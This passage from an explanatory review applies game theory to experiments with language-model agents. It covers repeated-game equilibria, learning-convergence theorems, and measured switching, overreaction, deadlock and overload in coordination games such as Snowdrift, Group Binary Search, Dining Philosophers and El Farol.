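| Snowdrift | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | Yes, if the game continues with probability 0.84 or more |
| Stag Hunt | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | Yes, always |
| Harmony | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | No |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player is tempted only in the AA rounds, where switching to B gains 2 points. Suppose the partner then plays B forever, so that every later round pays 1. The next round would have paid 1 anyway, but the one after that would have paid 3. The defector therefore loses 2 points in every second round from then on. If δ is the probability that the game continues after each round, the expected loss is

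2δ² + 2δ⁴ + 2δ⁶ + … = 2δ² / (1 − δ²).

This is at least 2 when δ² is at least 1/2, so δ must be at least about 0.71. A game with that δ lasts 3.4 rounds on average. Constant AA needs a δ of only 1/2, because a defector then loses 2 points in every later round.

In Snowdrift, a player can gain by deviating in both kinds of round. Waiting when the other shovels gains 2 points, and shovelling when both would otherwise stay stuck gains 1. The partner's harshest punishment is never to shovel again, which leaves the deviator to shovel alone for 1 point a round. Deviation is harder to deter in the AA rounds. Deterring it there requires 4δ² − δ − 2 ≥ 0, so δ must be about 0.84 or more, which means a game of more than six rounds on average.

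In Stag Hunt, players can sustain the pattern without a threat. AA and BB are both equilibria of the single round, so neither player gains by breaking the pattern, even in a game with a known last round. The pattern is wasteful, though, since constant AA would yield 5 points a round instead of 3.

In Harmony, a player who always plays A gets at least 3 points a round whatever the partner does, and the pattern yields only 2.5, so it can't be an equilibrium however patient the players are. Playing B in Harmony could still be part of some equilibria. A patient pair that played BB in fewer than two rounds out of five, and AA in the rest, would average more than 3 points, and the folk theorem would cover them. Their equilibrium would depend on each player threatening to punish the other by playing a dominated action forever. It's hard to believe that any agent has arrived at such a plan, but the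 payoffs alone don't exclude it.

Lorè and colleagues gave their agents no continuation probability. An agent that expected ten rounds on average would have used a δ of 0.9, which is high enough for both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift. In three of the four games, then, some equilibrium produces the pattern. This does not show that the agents were playing such an equilibrium, and tit-for-tat, the most familiar reciprocal strategy, cannot produce the pattern. Two tit-for-tat players who open with the same action repeat it forever, and two who open with different actions alternate between AB and BA, so they never move together from one shared action to the other.

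A short-sighted rule, in which each player chooses the best reply to the other's last move, would produce the pattern in Snowdrift. After AA, both players wait, which gives BB. Both then shovel, which returns them to AA, and the cycle repeats. The same rule gives constant BB in the Prisoner's Dilemma and constant AA in Harmony, so it can't explain why a pair would switch together in those games.

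### Measuring the distance

The gain from the best deviation measures how far a player is from equilibrium play. It is how much more the player could earn, on average, by changing its strategy while the others kept theirs. Unlike a yes-or-no test, it distinguishes a player who could gain a hundredth of a point from one who could gain five points. Game theorists call play an ε-equilibrium if no player could gain more than ε. When both players choose A in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each could gain 2 points in that round. In Snowdrift, two players who each choose A 40% of the time, instead of the equilibrium one third, earn 1.92 on average and could each gain only 0.08. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) adds up the gains of all players and calls the total the deficit, which is zero only at an equilibrium.

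For a single round, an experimenter can compute the gain from deviating using the payoffs and how often each player chooses each action. A repeated game is much harder, because the gain depends on how the partner would react to the deviation. Suppose two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma switch together between AA and BB, earning an average of 2 points a round. The recorded actions would be the same whether the partner follows a fixed schedule or would answer any departure with B forever. If the schedule is fixed, always playing B earns 5 and 1 in turn, an average of 3, for a gain of 1. If the partner would answer with B forever, a patient player can't gain anything by deviating.

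Sometimes the guarantee sets a minimum on what a player could gain by changing strategy. In Harmony, a player who earns 2.5 a round by switching together with the partner could gain at least 0.5 a round, whatever the partner's strategy. If the partner were following a fixed schedule, the gain would be 1.5.

One way around the problem is to use programs with known strategies as partners, as Huynh and colleagues did. Another is to have the partner defect and observe how the model reacts. GPT-4 defected permanently after its partner defected once. This is the threat in the folk theorem, although it couldn't have supported cooperation in equilibrium in a game of ten announced rounds.

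An experimenter can also show a language model a history that never took place, record its next move, and then try another history with the same model, which is hardly possible with people. With open-weight models, the experimenter can read off the exact probability of each action. Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games with the partner's latest message replaced. But there are too many possible histories to test them all, so even this method can only sample a strategy.

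### Whether learning leads to equilibrium

Players who start away from a Nash equilibrium do not always reach one, although economists have often defended the concept by saying that they eventually will. Several theorems show this, but each holds only under certain conditions. A language model that never settles is therefore not necessarily showing an unusual defect.

In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) called a rule for adjusting strategies uncoupled if each player's changes depend only on everyone's current strategies and that player's own payoffs. They proved that no uncoupled rule reaches equilibrium in every game, even among games that have only one equilibrium.

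One of their examples has three players in a circle, each with two options and each wanting to choose differently from the next player. In the only equilibrium, all three choose each option with probability 1/2. Player 3 wants to differ from player 1, so player 1's equilibrium probability must leave player 3 indifferent between the two options. That probability therefore depends on player 3's payoffs, not player 1's.

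A slight change to player 3's payoffs can produce a new equilibrium in which player 1 picks the first option 52% of the time while the others stay at 50%. A rule that leads to equilibrium must let player 1 stay at 52% in this new game. But player 1's own payoffs have not changed, so an uncoupled rule must also let it stay at 52% in the original game, where its equilibrium is 50%. The same argument applies to the other two players. No player therefore corrects its own error while the other two are at 50%, and Hart and Mas-Colell show that this makes the original equilibrium unstable.

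The theorem covers smooth rules without chance or memory. The sequel, Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that random experimentation and a memory of the last two rounds are enough to reach a pure-strategy equilibrium of the stage game wherever one exists. Under one such rule, each player repeats an action if no player changed action over the last two rounds and the player's own action was a best response, and otherwise chooses at random. Eventually the players play the same equilibrium twice in a row, and then they keep playing it.

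Language-model agents don't fit the conditions of the 2003 theorem. Their prompts usually state both players' payoffs, and the agents can see the whole history and choose with some randomness unless the temperature is 0. The four small games are also potential games, which Hart and Mas-Colell list as an exception. In a potential game, a single score rises whenever one player changes its action to its own advantage. If players improve one at a time, the score rises until no player can improve further, which is an equilibrium.

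Milionis and colleagues dropped the restriction on information and let players use every payoff in the game. They required only that the rule be continuous, with no randomness and no memory of past play. Even so, they found a variant of Rock-Paper-Scissors, with two players and three actions each, in which no such rule has exactly the equilibria as its long-run behaviour. From some starting points, play will cycle, settle on something other than an equilibrium or drift away from an equilibrium.

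The result holds because the equilibria of this game form a closed loop, while the set of all mixed strategies has no holes. A continuous movement can't gather a space without holes onto a loop, much as you can't shrink a drumskin onto its rim without tearing it. In some games with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the result still holds for approximate equilibria, where each player may fall short of its best-response payoff by up to about 0.09.

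*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) shows that the result depends on a strong definition of convergence and a degenerate game, meaning one with numerical coincidences among its payoffs. In any other game, players can follow a trivial rule that picks one equilibrium and moves straight towards it. But they must already know where that equilibrium is, and no efficient method for computing one in every game is known. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every rule that converges in all games is hard to compute at each step, unless an efficient method for finding equilibria exists, and they have proved this for two families of rules.

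This difficulty disappears in a game with two players and two actions, because a few lines of algebra are enough to find the equilibria. The impossibility theorems therefore don't explain why a pair of agents fails to settle on an equilibrium in Stag Hunt, though they may one day matter for large markets of AI agents.

### Beliefs that leave room for the truth

The theorems above concern equilibria of the single round. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, asks whether language models reach equilibria of the repeated game. The paper builds on a more positive theorem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993. In their model, players start with beliefs about each other's strategies, update them by Bayes' rule and always play a best response that takes future rounds into account. If the beliefs contain a "grain of truth",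 the players come to predict each other accurately and their play approaches an equilibrium of the repeated game.

The grain of truth means that a player never gives zero probability to something that can happen. Suppose a player believes that its partner either always plays A or always plays B, but the partner alternates. After two rounds the player has ruled out both possibilities, and Bayes' rule can no longer give it an updated belief.

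A language model gives some probability to every move its partner could make next, but this isn't enough to satisfy the condition. If the partner always plays A and the model forecasts A with 99% confidence in every round, the probability it gives to the partner playing A in all of the first n rounds is 0.99ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The forecasts have to become increasingly confident as the evidence comes in.

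As Kang recounts, John Nachbar later showed that players whose beliefs are broad enough to learn from often can't also play a best response after every possible history. Thomas Norman found that they only need to do both along the path that play actually takes, except in a class of games that resemble Rock-Paper-Scissors. This exception does not apply to the four small games.

Tests by Sobotka and colleagues showed that exact best response is the condition language models most clearly fail. Kang therefore replaces it with a looser rule. The agent randomly draws one guess about its partner's strategy, weighted by how likely it thinks each guess is, and plays a best response to that guess.

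The loss from this shortcut, as a share of the payoff range, is at most the chance that two such draws would differ. If an agent considers one strategy 90% likely and another 10% likely, the loss is at most 1 − 0.9² − 0.1², or 18% of the payoff range. This limit falls to zero as the agent becomes certain.

Kang's main theorem is that if all players learn to predict the path of play and eventually play nearly best responses to their beliefs, then from some point on they stay close to an approximate equilibrium of the rest of the game. This happens with probability 1 and for any margin of error, but the theorem sets no limit on how long it takes, so a test of ten rounds can neither confirm nor refute it.

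A second theorem covers agents that predict the partner's next move and best respond to it, as in the extra step that Akata and colleagues gave GPT-4. If all players do this without randomness and learn to predict correctly, they reach an equilibrium of the single round. Learning to predict correctly is a hard condition to meet. For example, two identical copies playing Snowdrift at temperature 0 with identical prompts can never meet it. If both predict that the other will shovel, both wait. If both predict that the other will wait, both shovel. Their predictions are wrong in either case, however long they play.

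The sampling rule also requires each agent to have a finite menu of strategies that includes the one its partner is using. Kang checks this condition for menus of eight. The menu for the Prisoner's Dilemma contains constant defection, six repeating patterns, and a trigger strategy, which cooperates until the partner first defects and then defects forever. If the partner follows the trigger strategy and both agents cooperate, each of the other seven strategies differs from the partner's actual play within four rounds.

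Kang explains that the menu omits "always cooperate" because no observation could distinguish it from the trigger strategy while both players keep cooperating. The best response to the trigger strategy is to cooperate, but the best response to an unconditional cooperator is to defect, so doubt about which one it faces could lead an agent away from cooperation. The omission removes that doubt.

The check also assumes that the partner already follows the equilibrium strategy. It shows that players would recognise an equilibrium they were already in, but not that they would reach one if they started elsewhere. A partner that runs the same procedure draws a new guess every round, so it follows a more complicated rule than any on the menu.

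### Five games with Qwen 3.5-27B

Kang tested these ideas by having two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model from February 2026, play five games: Battle of the Sexes, a Prisoner's Dilemma, and three that represent markets or aid. In one of those three, two brands choose when to run price promotions. In another, a seller chooses between high and low quality while a buyer decides whether to buy. In the last, a helper gains by helping whether or not the recipient works.

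Each game ran for 200 rounds and then continued with a probability of 0.75 after every round. Kang calculates that the threat of permanent punishment can sustain cooperation if this probability is at least 0.4 in this Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.25 in the seller and buyer game, so 0.75 is well above both minimums. Kang ran 20 games per condition and scored rounds 190 to 200.

The model played under three conditions. In the first, direct choice, it named an action with its usual written reasoning switched off. In the second, it predicted the partner's move and then chose its own. In the third, it only named the strategy that the partner seemed to be using. A program then simulated the rest of the game with each strategy on a menu and played the one that scored best.

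| Score in rounds 190 to 200 | Direct choice | Predict, then choose | Name a strategy, program chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium action, payoffs known | 100% in four games, 0% for seller and buyer | 100% | 100% |
| Cooperative pattern named in the prompt, payoffs known | 0% | 0% | 99.5% to 100% |
| Any equilibrium action, payoffs unknown | 69% to 100% | 60% to 100% | 90% to 100% |
| Cooperative pattern named in the prompt, payoffs unknown | 0% to 10% | 0% to 15% | 73% to 79% |

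A high score for "any equilibrium action" does not show that play had settled, because a round counts as a success if the pair's actions fit either an equilibrium of the single round or the cooperative pattern. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both count, so a pair that switched between them every round would score 100%.

For the cooperative pattern, the prompt described the strategy and told the model to "strongly expect" its partner to follow it. Under the third procedure, the model could succeed by repeating the name of that strategy, which the program would then carry out. The high scores show that the hint, model and program together can sustain cooperation for 200 rounds, but not that Qwen reasoned its way to an equilibrium, because it never chose a move in this condition.

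Direct choice and prediction failed with the same hint, which is more informative about the model than the failure of the two-step procedure. The wording of the second prompt explains much of that failure. It asks the model to imagine the outcome of each action in the current round, given its prediction, and to pick the better one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a model that expects cooperation and follows this instruction will defect, since defecting has a payoff of 5 instead of 3. This matches Kang's prediction that an agent that looks only one round ahead can reach an equilibrium of the single round but has no reason to keep up cooperation that depends on later rounds. Qwen's own reasoning was switched off, so the experiment leaves open whether the model would have looked further ahead by itself.

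## Cycling, overreaction and failure to settle

Kang counted pairs that switched between mutual cooperation and mutual defection as successes. In a September 2026 experiment by Lorè and colleagues, agents that could not exchange messages changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time. Two of the four models switched almost constantly, and the other two switched far less often.

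| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt | Harmony | Average | Average with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.2% | 99.5% | 93.3% | 99.8% | 94.4% | 11.3% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 95.2% | 98.5% | 80.5% | 92.7% | 91.7% | 18.2% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 52.3% | 42.5% | 25.1% | 27.9% | 37.0% | 28.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.0% | 53.8% | 16.7% | 13.4% | 32.0% | 17.5% |

The Harmony column is the strangest. Qwen switched actions 99.8% of the time there, even though B is a dominated action. Every switch means that an agent played the worse action in one of the two rounds.

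Falcon's switching rate in Snowdrift, 42.5%, is close to the 44% expected from two players using the mixed-strategy equilibrium. This is probably a coincidence, because Falcon switched even more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where players following the single-round equilibrium would never switch.

### Why chance can't produce these rates

An agent that chooses A with the same probability p in every round has a switching rate of 2p(1 − p). Rewriting the formula shows why this can't exceed one half:

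2p(1 − p) = 1/2 − 2(p − 1/2)².

The squared term can't be negative, so the rate is highest when p is 1/2. An agent that favours one action switches less, because it mostly repeats that action. To switch more than half the time, an agent has to make its choice depend on earlier play or on the round number.

In individual games, Qwen's agents switched actions at all nine opportunities in 91.5% of cases, and Granite's did so in 83.2%. An agent that tossed a fair coin each round would do so in one game out of 512. In Harmony, both agents alternated perfectly in 591 of 600 Qwen pairs. About 73% of those pairs alternated between AA and BB, and the rest between AB and BA.

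Lorè and colleagues offer a non-strategic explanation: the models may tend not to repeat their most recent output. An agent that last wrote "A" would then write "B". Two copies that opened with the same letter would switch together, and two that opened with different letters would swap letters each round. A preference for one letter doesn't explain the alternation, because it would produce long runs of that letter.

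The researchers did not test this idea, which would require changing how the prompt presents earlier rounds, but their results seem to favour it. Qwen switched about as often in Harmony as in Snowdrift, although the two games have quite different incentives. A strategic explanation would have to account for that similarity.

### What one sentence changes

In half of the games, agents exchanged one-sentence, non-binding messages, which economists call cheap talk. The average switching rate fell from 63.8% to 18.9%, and the rate for every combination of model and game ended below 50%.

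Agents mostly settled on A. Average payoffs rose by 0.4 to 1.0 points per agent per round, depending on the game. But both agents playing A is not an equilibrium of a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma or Snowdrift, so the messages made play steadier without necessarily bringing it closer to equilibrium.

Counting each framing separately gives 96 comparisons. Messages significantly reduced switching in 71 of them, made no clear difference in 20 and increased it in five. All five increases involved Falcon or Gemma in friendly settings. When the prompt presented the players as friends, Falcon switched more in Snowdrift and Harmony, and Gemma switched more in Stag Hunt and Harmony. Gemma also switched more in Stag Hunt when the players were colleagues.

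To test the messages' effect, the researchers replayed recorded games and replaced only the partner's latest message. For Qwen, the real message lowered the expected switching rate by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message, but unrelated text also lowered it by 7.4 points. Over half of the immediate effect therefore didn't depend on what the partner had written. Perhaps any sentence between one letter and the next weakens Qwen's tendency to avoid repeating its last output.

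Granite's behavior is harder to explain. Its switching rate was 73.5 points lower in games with messages, but the latest message had almost no immediate effect on it. The lower rate must come from something that builds up over a game, such as earlier messages or the agent's own promises.

The researchers also removed a component of Qwen's internal activations that separates messages about mutual benefit from self-serving ones, while it played the Prisoner's Dilemma with messages. Switching rose from 6% to 70%, but each choice was still about as certain as a 97% preference for one letter. Qwen had returned to regular alternation rather than wavering. The researchers did not remove a random component for comparison, so removing other components may have the same effect.

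### When everyone corrects the same error

It is hard to see how strongly an agent reacts when it can only choose between two letters. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) uses a guessing game called Group Binary Search, in which players choose whole numbers and win together if the numbers add up to a hidden target. They can't talk or see each other's numbers. After each round they all learn either only whether the total was too high or too low, or also by exactly how much. They have 15 rounds to reach the target.

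Suppose two agents each guess 25, and their guesses must total 60. Both read that the total is too low by 10. If both add 10, the total is 70, which is too high by 10. If both then subtract 10, they return to 25 each.

In general, if the total is off by e and each of n agents corrects the whole error, the group changes its total by −ne. The new error is

e − ne = (1 − n)e.

If two agents each correct the whole error e, the error becomes −e and then e again, so they oscillate forever. With three agents, it becomes −2e, then 4e, then −8e, and keeps growing until the guesses reach the limits of the allowed range. A group of n agents can avoid this if each corrects only its share, e/n, or if one agent corrects the whole error while the others repeat their previous guesses.

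Maini and colleagues measured how strongly whole groups reacted by fitting a line to the change in the group's total as a function of its error. A slope of −1 means that the group removes the error in one step. Human groups, whose data come from an earlier experiment, had an average slope of −0.767, so they typically left about 23% of the error for the next round. The models had an average slope of −1.386, so they typically overshot by about 39% of the error.

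At the average slope of −1.386, an error changes sign with each correction but shrinks, so an error of 30 would become −12, then 4, then −2, then 1. The oscillation would continue endlessly only if the slope reached −2, where errors stop shrinking. The models also did not each try to correct the whole error, since the slope would then be −2 in a group of two and −17 in a group of 17.

The next table compares slopes with the share of games solved when players learned the exact error. The models were prompted to think step by step. Small groups had two or three players, medium groups four to seven and large groups 10 to 17.

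| Players | Small: slope | Solved | Medium: slope | Solved | Large: slope | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.59 | 98% | −1.05 | 64% | −0.66 | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.99 | 98% | −1.27 | 80% | −1.69 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | −1.02 | 100% | −1.21 | 72% | −1.46 | 45% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.53 | 77% | −1.92 | 12% | −1.80 | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.86 | 48% | −1.87 | 4% | −1.63 | 5% |

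The two DeepSeek models did about as well as people in small groups and better than people in medium ones. Gemini and Llama overreacted most and rarely succeeded in groups larger than the small ones. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus dates from 2025 and the other three models from December 2024.

However, a single slope can't describe every group. With a slope of −1.63, an error of 300 would shrink to less than 1 within 15 rounds, but Llama's failed games in large groups ended an average of 129 away from the target. A group that swings forever between the same two totals has a slope of exactly −2, so the fitted values near −1.9 may combine many groups that never settled with a few that did.

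Knowing the exact error made some models worse. Without step-by-step prompts, Llama solved 52% of games in medium groups when it learned only that the total was too high or too low, and none when it learned the exact error. This fits the calculation above, since an agent that knows the exact error can try to correct all of it. For people, knowing the exact error raised the share of games solved from 48% to 64%. In small groups that learned only the direction of the error, the models with step-by-step prompts needed 6.7 to 8.1 rounds on average, compared with 9.3 for people.

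### Players who hold still

In medium and large groups, people changed their numbers less as the total approached the target. In games where players were told the exact error, 4% of people in small groups, 12% in medium groups and 19% in large groups never changed their number. No model agent kept the same number throughout. Nearly all the model agents changed their number in the early rounds, and many were still changing it at the end.

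Holding still is useful because it leaves fewer agents correcting the same error. If only m of the n agents move and each corrects the whole error e, the new error is (1 − m)e, so the group hits the target immediately when exactly one agent moves.

People also improved over the five games of each type in a session, by 0.57 rounds per game when told the exact error and by 0.91 when told only its direction. The models' performance mostly stayed the same. Maini and colleagues tried prompts that told agents to develop a consistent role and to react less if others were reacting too much, but these did not reliably help. Giving the agents different sampling temperatures also made little difference.

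The researchers changed the habit by training Qwen2.5-14B with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. An agent earned a reward only if it kept its previous number and gave a reason that another model, GPT-4.1 mini, judged coherent. Agents almost never repeated a guess before training, but almost always did by the end.

The intermediate versions did best, often solving more games in fewer rounds. This makes sense because a group in which nobody moves can never fix its error. If five agents each move with probability 1/5, exactly one moves in about 41% of rounds. The reward did not depend on whether holding still helped the group, so training changed how often agents moved but gave them little incentive to learn when to move.

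### Five copies and five forks

Agents in a guessing game can reach the right total by chance without dividing up the work, but some tasks require them to act differently from one another. A classic example from computer science is the Dining Philosophers problem, which Edsger Dijkstra formulated in 1965. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, they are in deadlock, because each holds one fork and waits for a neighbour to give up another.

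*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) gave the dining philosophers problem to copies of five models and to a program that picks its actions at random. Each run lasts up to 30 steps, and at each step a philosopher can take the left fork, take the right fork, put down what it holds or wait. The table shows how often groups of five deadlocked when acting simultaneously and when acting in turn, and how many meals each group ate per step when acting simultaneously.

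| Agent | Deadlock, all at once | Deadlock, in turn | Meals per step, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random program | 13% | 0% | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% | 0.15 |

Every model deadlocked more often than the random program, although each rate comes from only 20 or 30 games and the gap for GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. The deadlock rate understates how well the better models played. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 ate about 50% more meals than the random program. The benchmark counts a deadlock as soon as every fork is taken and no philosopher holds two, even though a philosopher could still put a fork down.

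The random program does well because chance breaks the symmetry. If each philosopher tossed a coin between left and right in the first step, all five would choose the same side only one time in 16. Copies of a model, by contrast, tend to reach the same conclusion at the same time, as the smaller models that Sinishaw and colleagues tested did in anti-coordination games.

Acting in turn removes this problem, since each philosopher sees what the last one did. Claude Opus 4.5 still stalled in 60% of those games, but for a different reason. It spent about 36% of its actions waiting, compared with 11% for Gemini, and many games ran out of time with philosophers holding one fork and not releasing it.

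For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most, the researchers tried several remedies with all philosophers acting at once:

| Change | Deadlock |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% |
| Instruction to think about what the others will do | 5% |
| Instruction to wait a turn or two at random | 0% |
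| Even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first, odd-numbered the left | 0% |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10% |

One round of messages was enough to steady play in the pairs studied by Lorè and colleagues, but it barely helped the five philosophers. This is probably because two agents that both announce "A" can then both play A, whereas five philosophers that all announce "left" learn only that their choices clash and need another round to resolve it. The numbering rule worked best overall, with 0.73 meals per step. Random waiting avoided deadlock but produced only 0.28.

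Hasan and BusiReddyGari tried the message and prompt remedies on only one model, and under the same default protocol the models ranged from 25% to 90%. Their conclusion that the protocol determines the outcome, not the model's capability, is therefore too strong. The results do show that Gemini could follow a rule for dividing the forks once it had one, though its copies rarely arrived at such a division without help.

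### Too many at the bar

The economist W. Brian Arthur described a similar problem in 1994, using a bar called El Farol that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded. If everyone expects the bar to be empty, everyone goes. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) uses this game to model machines that share electricity or computing power. In each round, three or four agents decide whether to request one unit of a resource, and the system overloads if requests exceed its capacity. An agent earns 1 point for requesting when there is room or for staying away when there isn't, and otherwise loses 1 point.

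The system has four agents and a capacity of two, so it overloads whenever three or four agents request a unit. If each agent decided by coin toss, this would happen in 31.25% of rounds. The study's smaller models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded the system in 53.8% of rounds, and its larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) did so in 72.5%.

Mori and Johnson present this as evidence that smarter agents can make a system less safe, but they warn that the comparison is confounded because the personalities in the prompts and the method of adding randomness varied between runs along with model size. Personality had a large effect in their experiments with three agents and a capacity of one. Agents described as cautious in the prompt overloaded the system in 25% of rounds, about the same as the 25.9% for agents that each request with probability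 one third. Contrarian agents overloaded it in 70% of rounds, agents that expected trends to continue in 81%, and optimists in 89%.

The researchers' explanation is that similar agents draw similar conclusions from the same recent history, so their requests rise and fall together. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices and each requests with probability p, the variance of total demand is

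Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With four agents, a correlation of 0.5 makes the variance of total demand 2.5 times as large as it would be if the agents were independent. Demand then misses capacity by more, even if the two match on average.

However, correlation can't explain the whole result for the larger models. An overload needs at least three requests, so a system that overloads in 72.5% of rounds receives an average of at least 0.725 × 3, or about 2.2, requests per round, which is more than its capacity of two. These agents must have requested too often, in addition to any tendency to move together.

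An overload can also be an equilibrium of the single round. If three of the four agents request a unit, each of the three loses a point. Any one of them would still lose a point by staying away, because the system would then have room and the agent would have missed out. The fourth agent earns a point and would lose one by joining, so no agent can gain by changing its choice alone. An overload in which all four request is not an equilibrium, because any of them would gain by staying away.

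Some agents settled into fixed habits that worked badly for them. Three requested a unit in every round and never received one, so they would have scored at least as well by never requesting. At the other extreme, about a quarter of the agents requested a unit in only 20% of rounds, and their longest stretch without one averaged 73.5 rounds.

### Trouble with randomising

Agents that can't communicate can solve El Farol simply, by each requesting at random with the right probability. None of the groups of agents that Mori and Johnson identified did this.

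Rock-Paper-Scissors tests randomising more directly, since an opponent can exploit any pattern. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* changed the usual payoffs so that the equilibrium was to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter each. Six models from 2024 and early 2025 played 50-round matches. In 63 of 126 model runs, the next move depended on whether the agent had just won, lost or tied. The same was true of 36 of 90 people, so people also had trouble randomising, though slightly less often than the models.

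The models were also slower than people to exploit an opponent's pattern. One simple program repeated its move after a loss and otherwise followed a fixed rule. People won an average of 6.4 more rounds than they lost against it, while the models lost 6.4 more than they won.

Sampling adds little randomness when a model gives one answer a probability of 97%. Mori and Johnson found that flipping the agent's final choice 15% of the time preserved more variety than a sampling temperature of 0.7. A developer who wants an agent to randomise would do better to have it call a random-number generator than to ask it to be unpredictable.

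### Play that does settle

Agents have less trouble settling when the game allows them all to do the same thing. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had three copies of a model play a public goods game that they were told would last ten rounds. In each round, an agent either keeps 10 points or contributes them to a pot, which the experimenter multiplies by 1.1, 2 or 2.9 and splits equally among the three. A contributor gets back at most 9.7 of its own 10 points, so an agent always earns more by keeping them, whatever the others do.

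The tested models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. At first, about 40% to 60% of agents contributed, and the three copies often chose differently. This mismatch shrank over the ten rounds for all three models and nearly disappeared for Mistral Large. The models converged on keeping their points, which is the equilibrium.

Low mismatch alone doesn't prove that play has settled, because three agents that switched together would also match. The steady fall in contributions suggests that these agents did settle, but some prompts helped by telling agents to be selfish. Those agents matched each other almost immediately, while agents told to be cooperative still differed late in the game.

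In one market experiment, play settled away from the single-round equilibrium. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, used Gemini 3.1 Pro in a Cournot game, a standard model of firms that compete by choosing quantities. Each of two agents picks a quantity x and earns x × (15 − total quantity). The best response to a partner's quantity y is (15 − y)/2, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose 5, which earns them 25 points each. Choosing 3.75 each would maximize their joint payoff, with each agent earning 28.1 points.

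Both agents opened with 5. One dropped to 4 in round two and then to 3.75, and the other had followed it to 3.75 by round five. Either could have raised its payoff for that round to 31.6 by choosing 5.625 instead, so their play settled, but not at an equilibrium of the single-round game.

The researchers then made one agent's quantity jump to 5.625. Its partner responded with 5, then returned to 3.75 once the first agent had cut its quantity to 2.5. Readiness to retaliate and forgive can sustain cooperation in a long game, but these agents knew that the game had ten rounds. Near the end, one raised its quantity to 4.5, and in the last round an agent played 5.25, the best response to 4.5.

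The cooperative prompt gave the agents a good deal of help. The published example, written for a related bidding game, explains that lower bids benefit everyone and advises agents to signal cooperation, match it and punish exploitation. Agents told to think only about the current round moved to the equilibrium. Agents given the number of rounds but no hints about cooperation changed their actions very slowly, and where they ended up depended on their opening moves. When agents weren't told whether there were more rounds, play became unstable. The same model in the same kind of game could therefore settle in two different places or fail to settle, depending on a few sentences in the prompt.

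### What the agents can see

Yao and colleagues report that in versions of the market with more than two agents, the agents cooperated when they could see each other's individual actions but behaved erratically when they saw only the total. The total is enough for an agent to calculate its best response, because its payoff depends only on its own quantity and the total. But the total does not show who is cooperating, so an agent cannot use it to match or punish a particular agent.

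More information can also make things worse. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) ran 1,080 games of 20 rounds, each with ten copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. By default, an agent saw only its own history and a brief summary of the group's last result. They varied the number of added links, each of which let one agent see another's past actions, from none to all 90 possible.

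Extra links between agents helped or made no difference in three games where copying others tends to serve the group: a number-guessing game like Group Binary Search, a Stag Hunt and a game about exploring unknown options. They lowered the group's total payoff in two public goods games and a version of El Farol. In the standard public goods game, the group did best when agents couldn't see anyone else's actions. The agents mostly imitated low contributions, so each additional link helped free-riding spread.

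The decline was sometimes uneven. One public goods game paid out only if contributions reached a threshold, so seeing others could spread free-riding but could also help the group reach it. The group's payoff fell from 3,628 with no links to 3,057 with 40, rose to about 3,570 at some point between 55 and 70, and fell to 2,793 with all 90.

With the number of links fixed at 40, the layout made little difference in the games where copying helps. In the other three games, the worst layout was two tight clusters joined by a narrow bridge, with group payoffs 13% to 33% lower than under the best layout.

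The split between three games that gain and three that lose is suggestive, but six games are too few to establish a rule. Even a perfect three-three split would arise by luck one time in 20. The researchers also adjusted two of the games beforehand so that information could make a difference, and in El Farol they chose settings that made attendance swing. All ten agents were copies of a single small model, from the same series as the model that alternated persistently in the study by Lorè and colleagues.

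When agents could see individual actions, the market agents cooperated more and Qwen's agents in the public goods game cooperated less, although both games tempt players to take advantage of others. The market agents used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model than Qwen, and their prompt explained how to use the information, while Qwen's prompt only listed what the others had done.

### How common unsettled play is

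Constant switching is common, but not universal, among small open models that can't exchange messages. In Lorè and colleagues' experiment, the switching rate was above one half in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and game, and eight of those 10 involved Qwen or Granite. The model affected switching more than the game did, although Gemma and Falcon switched least in Stag Hunt and Harmony, where both players do best by always choosing A.

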